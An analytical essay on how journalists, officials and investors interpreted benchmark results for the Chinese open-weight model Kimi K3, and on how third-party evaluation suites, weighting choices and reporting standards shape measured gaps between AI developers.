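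Axios's coverage of Kimi K3 became more certain overnight. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) said that K3 "may rival" the best American systems, and warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it did real work. The next day, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) opened by saying that America's commanding lead was gone. Both stories relied on Arena's rankings for front-end coding and for text, so the added certainty did not come from a new kind of test. By July 18, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) described the lead as "all but erased".

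The text of the July 17 story was more defensible than its headline. Axios wrote that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago", which fits Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on stronger models.

Other outlets were more careful. Washington Examiner's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and Sol overall but first in front-end coding. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treated the Arena result as a hint that the gap between the US and China could be closing faster than expected. At the other extreme, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put the lag at "zero months, zero weeks".

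Research on science news suggests that exaggeration often starts with the press release. In *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 releases from British universities with the resulting news stories. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. K3 does not fit this pattern well, because Moonshot said plainly that the model was behind.

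Journalists also depend heavily on companies for AI news. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 British articles about AI and found that nearly 60% centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Neither study measured how reporters handle benchmark scores, and both predate ChatGPT.

### From one test to general ability

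K3's front-end win was probably real. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives Arena ratings of 1679 for K3, 1631 for Fable 5 and 1618 for Sol. With a 48-point lead, K3 should win about 57% of the votes against Fable 5, so voters slightly preferred its pages. A win deserves less trust if the margin is within the test's error, the developer chose the settings, or the leaderboard model differs from the released one.

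Ties need even more care, because two models can tie on a small test even when one is better. If two models each pass half of the same 41 tasks, and their results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 22 percentage points either side of zero. A tie supports parity only if the interval is narrow enough to rule out a gap that would matter.

How much readers can infer about general ability from a win depends on how they heard of it. The model in the earlier example trails its rival by 5 points on average but still wins about one test in five, whereas an equal model would win half. If readers had chosen the test in advance, a win would therefore multiply the odds of parity, relative to a 5-point deficit, by 2.5.

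But if the model takes 20 independent tests and readers hear only about its best result, a win is almost worthless as evidence. The weaker model has a 99% chance of winning at least one test, and an equal model would almost certainly win one too. The coverage of K3 is closer to this case, because reporters led with front-end coding after K3 had come first in it.

One test can stand for general ability if models' scores on it closely track their scores on many other tests, even among models of similar strength. Otherwise readers need results from several domains, which independent testers soon provided for K3.

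Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 57, and described it as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI then tested K3's hacking ability using ExploitBench, the Chrome test from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, and "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table includes the exact ExploitBench scores reported by The Decoder.

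| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison with American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First | 48 points above Fable 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software tasks) | First, with 53% | Ahead of all of them |
| AA-Briefcase (long knowledge-work tasks) | Second | Behind only Fable 5 |
| Vals AI's overall ranking | Second | Behind Fable 5, ahead of Sol |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Third, with 57 | Behind Fable 5 and Sol |
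| Epoch AI's index | Between two older OpenAI models | A lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (preliminary) | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | That model was seven months old |
| The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 on average | Step 28.5 for the best |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% on average for the leading models |

These results justify much of the enthusiasm. K3 was third or better on five of the nine measures, including AA-Briefcase, whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps private. The results also rule out general parity with Fable 5, which was ahead on both overall rankings and on AA-Briefcase. The gap was very large in hacking. The best American models reached the most serious level of attack, running their own code on the target, on 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while K3 reached it on none.

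K3's lag differs even between the two composite indexes. Scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, about a quarter of its lag on Epoch's. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 was strong at both. Scaling01 treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, for general capability.

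### From released models to the state of the race

Even if two models tied in every domain, their developers could still differ in capability, because either may have a stronger model that is restricted or unreleased. Anthropic's strongest model in July was Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. Moonshot may also have had a better model in development. Mowshowitz estimated that Moonshot lagged by at least three months, because K3 still seemed solidly behind Mythos Preview, an older restricted model that Anthropic had announced on April 7.

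Safeguards can also keep a product's score from reflecting its developer's ability. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. But Anthropic's safeguards had passed 35% of Fable 5's tasks to a weaker model, and Moonshot acknowledged in a footnote that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

These objections don't apply to customers choosing a model, because they can't buy Mythos 5 if Anthropic won't sell it to them, and they get Fable 5 with its safeguards. Treating a developer's best released model as its best model is also reasonable when companies release models soon after finishing them, but it is riskier when they hold models back for safety reasons, as Anthropic did.

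The last step, inferring from equality today that the gap is closing, can fail because of launch dates. If a leader releases a better model every January and July, and a follower matches it every June and December, the follower draws level with the best model on the market at each launch and falls a full generation behind a month later. Reporters could announce twice a year that the follower had caught up, although it would always be matching a five-month-old model.

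Launch timing explains less about K3 than about many other models. When Moonshot announced it, Sol was a week old and Fable 5 was 37 days old, so K3 was competing with new models. The stronger objection is that one model is too little evidence of a trend. K3's lag was within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI had measured for earlier Chinese models, though near the low end.

If each new release lagged by less on the same set of tests, that would be good evidence that the gap was closing. The two indexes give conflicting evidence on whether this is happening. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but show no overtaking on Epoch's.

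### What investors were reacting to

Technology shares fell around the world on Friday, July 17, the day after the launch. CNN's Towfighi and Isidore reported in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough* that the Nasdaq lost 1.4%. According to OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026), Nvidia fell 2.8%, and share indexes fell 6.5% in Taipei, 4% in Tokyo and 3% in Shanghai.

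K3 was only one possible cause. Gordon noted that a selloff in chip shares was already under way, and The Next Web also listed disappointing company results, the Iran war and worries about interest rates. AI shares had been volatile all week. South Korea's main index rose 6.2% on one day and fell 6.4% and 8.9% on two others, all before K3 could have affected it, since the Korean market was closed on July 17.

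Falling share prices are also poor evidence that investors believed in parity. A model that is several months behind can still take customers from the leaders if it is cheaper, or force them to cut their prices. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, had one of the largest falls, losing almost 30% in Hong Kong. Investors would have had reason to sell Z.ai if they thought Moonshot had overtaken it, but little reason to sell because they thought China had overtaken the United States.

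K3's price advantage depended on the comparison. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only slightly less than Sol at $1.04.

### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

Many people compared K3's launch with that of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests of mathematics and coding. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion.

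In Mowshowitz's account, benchmark scores were only part of the reason DeepSeek seemed to have caught up. People compared the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on computing for one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek also offered a free app that displayed the model's reasoning, which was new to most users, and it launched R1 just before a series of American releases. Mowshowitz writes that within two weeks it was clear the American companies were still ahead.

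Later measurements also show a gap. Mowshowitz estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind overall, though closer in some respects, and every model that led Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 also had little practical use, whereas K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

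The US government could have corrected the public's impression of R1 much sooner. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. The British and American institutes published their findings on K3 a week after its launch.

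### How officials used the results

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, responded to K3 within a day. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he noted that a Chinese model had taken first place in Arena's front-end ranking for the first time and was "at or near the frontier" on other benchmarks. He then argued that the United States would lose the AI race if it kept banning new data centers and required federal approval for new models. The ranking was accurate, but it is not proof that regulation had slowed American companies. Axios observed that Sacks had been recommending the same policy for years.

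People who wanted tighter controls on China could use the same result. Gordon guessed that K3 might lead Washington either to loosen its controls on American models or to try harder to hold back Chinese ones. Restrictions were under discussion before K3 existed. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects cites reporting that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would bar American companies from dealing with them without a licence.

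The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has described the American lead over China in AI differently at different times. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, it put the lead at "likely closer to just three months" instead of the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Both numbers fall outside the range Epoch has measured. In April 2026, the committee listed "lagging model capabilities" among the results of China's weakness in chipmaking while arguing for stricter enforcement of chip controls.

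By November 20, 2026, the committee was warning that Chinese models were uncomfortably close to the frontier. That day, it published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. One finding attributes this use to cost, customisation and "near-frontier performance". The committees' descriptions can all be true, since a model five months behind is both lagging and near the frontier. But each emphasis suited the policy the committee was recommending.

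In the foreword, the two chairmen write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. They cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. They also cite NIST, which called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

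Neither result supports general parity, and the chairmen do not claim it. NIST's finding compares Zhipu's model only with other open-weight models. The developer's finding covers one kind of hacking and comes from a company that probably competes with Zhipu. Mythos Preview was then five months old, so even if the finding is right, Zhipu's lag in this skill was about five months instead of six. The chairmen's better argument is that users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, which makes a five-month lead less reassuring.

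Other participants in the debate used broader measures. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch's seven-month average when asking Congress in April to act against China's illicit acquisition of American AI. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind", and used this to criticise the administration for failing to test the models for content manipulation. Sacks also treated the gap as small, but used it to argue for less government control.

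### Reading too little into a result

Dismissing a real advance as test-gaming is just as wrong. K3 scored 732 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark on which it should have done badly if Moonshot had merely tuned it to popular ones. Moonshot's own harness does not seem to have inflated the scores either. On the coding test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's harness and 67.3% with a standard one, and on Moonshot's in-house coding test it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot's.

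Some people attributed K3's success to distillation from American models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. McGuire thinks China is still six to eight months behind and increasingly dependent on American technology. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little and puts the gap at three to five months. This dispute matters for predicting what Moonshot could do without American models to learn from, but it does not change what K3 can do now.

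Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He calls K3 a very good model but expects it to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks. Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which uses more text than many customers will pay for. After adjusting for the weaker performance he expects in practice, Mowshowitz gave a median estimate of six months for the lag.

The other mistake is to treat one bad result as a sign of general weakness. After the British and American institutes published their hacking assessment, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited it as evidence that K3 still trailed the leading American models and that the United States still led in frontier AI. Both claims were true, but the assessment covered only hacking, and the institutes called it preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. They also found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and that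 it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models.

K3 may have been unusually weak at hacking for a model of its general ability. Mowshowitz relays one possible explanation, that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 refuses many hacking requests, so K3 would have had few examples to learn from. If so, ExploitBench would exaggerate the overall gap, much as front-end coding results hid it. The weakness also may not last. If the finding about Zhipu's model in the House report is right, a Chinese open-weight model was able to build complete exploits about two months after K3 had failed to build one on any of the 41 tasks.

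Lutnick had drawn a broad conclusion before, when CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. He announced that "American AI dominates" and credited the president's AI plan for making the evaluation possible. Officials gain from a wide gap because it makes their policies look successful, and closed American developers gain because it helps justify their prices. A narrow gap helps Moonshot, which told investors after the launch that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months. It also helps people who want fewer rules for American companies or more restrictions on Chinese ones.

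## Common test suites run by third parties

Developers, officials and reporters can all pick the results that suit them. One remedy is for an outside organisation to choose the tests and run them on every model. Several organisations now do this, which removes much of the distortion from developers' choices. But the organisations' own choices of tests, weights and settings also affect the size of the measured gap between developers.

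### What a comparison suite has to do

To prevent selective disclosure, a tester should publish its tests, weights and scoring rules before it has any results, and then publish every result. It should run each developer's current model itself, so that no developer can leave out a strong competitor or compare its new model with a rival's old one. Keeping some questions private limits contamination. If the tester also publishes its prompts, harness, budgets and number of attempts, readers can judge whether the settings favoured one model. With margins of error, they can also judge whether a lead is larger than chance would produce.

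CAISI comes close to meeting most of these rules. Its GLM-5.2 assessment included 95% confidence intervals for its ratings and described its tests and statistical method in appendices. CAISI also used results for 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a type of regression model can often estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely than the usual methods.

A tester eventually has to replace a saturated test, but the new test changes what the published gap means. Suppose a leading model scores 95% and a follower 92% on the old test, and they score 60% and 48% on a harder replacement. The gap grows from 3 points to 12, although neither model has changed. On both tests, the leader's odds of success are between 1.6 and 1.7 times the follower's.

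To keep the series intact, the tester can run both tests on the same models for a while and use the overlap to put the new scores on the old scale. It has to do this while the older models are still available, because developers eventually withdraw closed models.

Some of these rules conflict. Readers can't inspect questions that the tester holds back. A tester also can't fix a long series of tests in advance, because it chooses each new test after seeing how models did on earlier ones.

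### How Epoch AI links different tests

No model has been tested on every benchmark, so a plain average would depend on which ones each model was tested on. When Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, they fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Models that have taken several tests link those tests on a common scale. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test, a new model scored 50% on a hard test, and the two have no test in common. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

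An error in a linking score affects the other models too. If the third model had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, its true position would be only 1 unit above the easy test. The true gap between the old model and the new one would then be 3 units instead of 4, although neither was contaminated. In the real index, many models link the tests, which reduces the effect of such errors.

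Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. The calculation automatically gives more weight to benchmarks that provide more information about ability. Epoch still chooses the benchmarks, and looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It recalculates everything when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested that model again.

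Because this method adjusts for test difficulty, a developer gains nothing by reporting only easy tests, but it can still gain by reporting the tests that suit its model unusually well. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores in their reports. It reduces the effect by adding its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome. This works well for models that outsiders have tested widely, but less well for a new model whose few results come mostly from its developer.

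The index also has other problems that come from its sources. Ho and colleagues note that outside results generally use different harnesses for different models. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far these models trail closed ones.

Dropping suspect benchmarks from a test suite can change the measured gaps between models even when it barely changes their ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates models' abilities from benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of AI services was falling at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination kept the ranking almost identical (0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but it changed the spacing between models enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a measured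 fall of 0.73. A stable ranking is a common defence of an imperfect suite, but it doesn't show that a gap stated in points or months is right.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis deals with missing results by running models on one fixed set of tests. However, Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of data on AI models, notes that a model's page may show an estimated total until an independent evaluation is complete.

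In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
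| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the total. Artificial Analysis had already removed GPQA-Diamond in September because leading models had saturated it. In announcing that change, the company said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and scoring rules, though it uses a developer's recommended randomness setting if there is one. It repeats most of the smaller tests three or five times. On AA-Briefcase, a test made up of long office projects, AI judges grade much of the work. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because a mixed panel is less likely than a single judge to favour one model family. No Chinese or European model is on the panel, so if judges do prefer work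 that resembles their own, other developers are at a disadvantage.

AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating, which the company converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point lead in the rating adds 5 percentage points on that test and 0.75 points on the whole index. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change the published total.

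The choice of questions within a test also affects the gap. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt, leaving 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on these and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, an 11-point gap. If both models would also have solved the 30 easy questions, the gap on the full set would be about 6 points. Dropping questions that every strong model can answer saves money and makes differences easier to see, but it also makes the gap in points much wider than on the full test.

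The new index widened the apparent gap between open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, but its weights were not yet public. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

Part of the gap's increase from 3 to 12 points probably comes from a wider scale. The difference between low and maximum reasoning effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Version 5 therefore spreads the same model's results 1.5 to 2 times as widely, which would turn a 3-point gap into one of 4 to 6. The rest must come mainly from tests on which open-weight models do worse. Contamination of the old tests might have hidden some of this weakness, but the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not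 among the private tests.

### How weights can reverse two models

Artificial Analysis published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on four of the nine tests. The table combines these scores using two sets of weights. The first keeps the proportions that the four tests have in the index. The second might suit a company that mainly writes software.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Index proportions | Software company |
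|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | 30% | 50% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | 20% | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | 30% | 20% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 72% | 20% | 10% |

Astra leads by 58.7 to 57.3 with the index proportions, but Opus 5.5 leads by 54.5 to 53.6 with the software company's weights. The scores are the same in both calculations, and both sets of weights are reasonable. Astra's CritPt score is from high effort, and its other seven are from maximum effort. On the full nine-test index, Opus 5.5 leads by 58 to 57.

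Astra's lead in the first calculation depends on CritPt, where it is 11 points ahead. With only 40 questions, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 10 points, so a different sample of physics questions might also have reversed the models' order.

Whoever picks the test suite helps determine the gap between models' scores. Wohnig and colleagues give an extreme example in which two models each solve half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails. The first model scores 100% and the second scores zero.

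Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the score on every test, so readers can apply their own weights, and by stating how much the weights would have to change before another model led. In the example, if the two science tests keep their 3-to-2 ratio, Opus 5.5 leads whenever the other two tests have more than about 63% of the weight. A lead that holds under any reasonable weighting is good evidence of a general gap. Giving all models equal practice before testing would also help, because it makes different benchmarks agree more closely. No weighting is neutral, though, so when each model leads on some of the tests, a single number can't show which is better.

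### Services that combine several models

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" first with 60 points, ahead of Opus 4.8 alone with 56. The top entry combined two models.

For a customer, this is a fair comparison, because the combination is what Anthropic sells. It is less suited to measuring how far one developer's best model leads another's. If a service passes 10% of tasks to a fallback, its score can differ by up to 10 points from what the stronger model would have scored alone. Testers can label such entries, as Artificial Analysis did, and report the share of tasks passed on. But the developer of a closed model could also route requests between models without announcing it, and a tester who sees only the answers could not reliably tell.

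### Money and access

Independent testers often depend on the companies they test, for example for early access to models. In *Opus 5* (2026), Artificial Analysis says it supported Anthropic in evaluating Claude Opus 5 before its release. Early access lets a tester publish on launch day, when most people form their opinion of a model. A tester that relies on this access may hesitate to publish something the developer would dislike.

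Companies that release their own AI models can also contribute to the tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a defensive cybersecurity index that combines open benchmarks with benchmarks from partners, including NVIDIA and IBM. Epoch AI has taken money from Google DeepMind for research and from OpenAI for FrontierMath.

These ties are reasons to check a tester's results, but they don't show that any result is wrong. The best safeguard is for several testers with different funders to measure the same models. Other testers can rerun a public test after release, so a tester that had flattered a developer would risk exposure. They can't rerun a private test, so readers have to rely on whether different testers' overall results agree.

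Government testers don't need developers' money, and they can get access that private companies usually can't. When CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3, they ran the closed American models without their system-level safeguards. Their access to K3 was more limited, and because of how it was hosted, they ran only some of their hacking tests.

But governments have their own interest in the size of the gap. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, which include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition between the United States and China.

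AISI's published conclusions are more about danger than rank. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it network access. That conclusion would hold whether K3 was three months behind the leaders or nine. A tester assessing danger can tolerate some error in measuring the gap, and AISI has said that it probably slightly underestimates open-weight models because it didn't tune its tests to them.

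Governments also depend on private companies for some of their tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI partnered with CAISI (now called CAISSI) to produce DualChem, a test of chemistry risks. Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

Access to closed models still depends on developers' consent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Neither private nor government testers have fully solved this problem.

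NIST is also building a broader testing service to which developers voluntarily submit models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme, which NIST announced in July 2026. Researchers supply unpublished datasets, NIST withholds them from developers, and every model is scored on the same criteria. This design meets several requirements for a comparison suite. But the first tests cover only quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST warned that the early results would not predict general performance.

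### Supervised exams for models

Outsiders also can't check private tests. Wohnig and colleagues object that a private test's owner alone decides who may take it, what it contains and how to score it. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, they propose testing models under supervision, as universities and professions test people.

Before the exam, the question writers publish a hash of each question and answer but keep the questions themselves secret. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. All models then take the exam in the same sealed software environment, which records their answers. Afterwards, the organisers reveal a random selection of questions so that others can check them against the hashes and look for mistakes or leaks. In every round, the organisers replace a fixed share of the questions.

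Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench, in which a network of participants writes and reviews the questions. Participants who do good work gain influence over the scores, and those who break the rules face penalties. Any developer can enter by paying for the computing. Its report gives separate results for subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as a total. The researchers see PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks rather than a replacement.

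This is the best available reply to the objection about private tests. The hashes would prove that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results, and the random selection would let outsiders judge the quality of the questions. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, a selection of 30 would include at least one 96% of the time. But the hashes can't prove that the authors chose the questions without knowing which model they would favour, and outsiders would find the faulty questions only after the scores had come out.

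Third parties also have difficulty keeping their test questions secret from developers. Either the developer gives its model to the testers, which companies with closed models rarely do, or the testers send their questions to the developer's computers. ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 because of this problem. Testers could use each question only once, but writing enough good questions would then be expensive. Each new test would also be slightly easier or harder than the last, so testers would need to make scores comparable across rounds, for instance by giving every new test to the same older open-weight models.

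If a common suite succeeds, developers will train their models for it. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that developers understand how to do it much better than anyone understands how to create meaningful new tests. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index may contain an example. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 29 points behind the leader. Moonshot may have trained the model for the better-known test, or the model may be weaker at science.

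Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from practicing on similar tasks, but that practice does less harm when the suite covers a broad range of useful tasks. Replacing the questions regularly also helps if testers can write good ones as fast as developers can prepare for the old ones, but nobody has yet shown that testers can keep this up for years.

### Reporting standards and legal duties

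Where developers still run their own tests, fuller reporting would at least show readers how comparable the results are. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The standard has six groups of criteria, which cover what danger a test is relevant to, how its makers built and scored it, how the tester elicited the model's abilities, how the model did, how people did, and what the developer concluded. In a good report, the developer names the exact model version, the active safeguards and the number of runs, gives margins of error, and states in advance what result would prove the conclusion wrong. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent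 body and include that body's statement in the report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied these criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had worked on STREAM. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but none met the other seven. No report included a sample question and answer, a full description of its elicitation, or a concrete account of what would disprove its conclusions. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the review measured ordinary practice rather than compliance. It covered some of the most detailed reports available, and none from a Chinese or European developer.

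The choice of test version can hide a capability gap. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology skills, using a version that asked for the single correct answer to each question. When the test's makers used their own harder version, which requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report said which version it had used, but Reed and colleagues point out that readers could easily miss what this meant for the result.

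Google's report gave margins of error for its version of the same test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no margins of error. Each company could improve its report by copying what the others already do. Even reports that met every STREAM criterion might not be comparable, because STREAM doesn't require developers to run the same tests or to include their rivals.

Official guidance has the same limitation. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, is voluntary. In November the agency published another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

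An international network of government AI institutes issued its own guide in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide does not cover how to interpret results, although misreadings of benchmark results often start there. It also excludes agentic evaluations, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. CAISI found the largest gaps on agentic evaluations, between models that looked equal on other tests.

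The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results, and to give this information to regulators on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. This rule comes closest to requiring comparable results, but the act itself doesn't name the tests or settings, and the full documentation goes to regulators, not the public. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act asks companies to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

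California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

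None of these laws requires two developers to run the same test with the same settings and publish the scores. The American laws are about severe risks, so a developer could obey them and still choose which coding and mathematics results to publish and which rivals to compare itself with.
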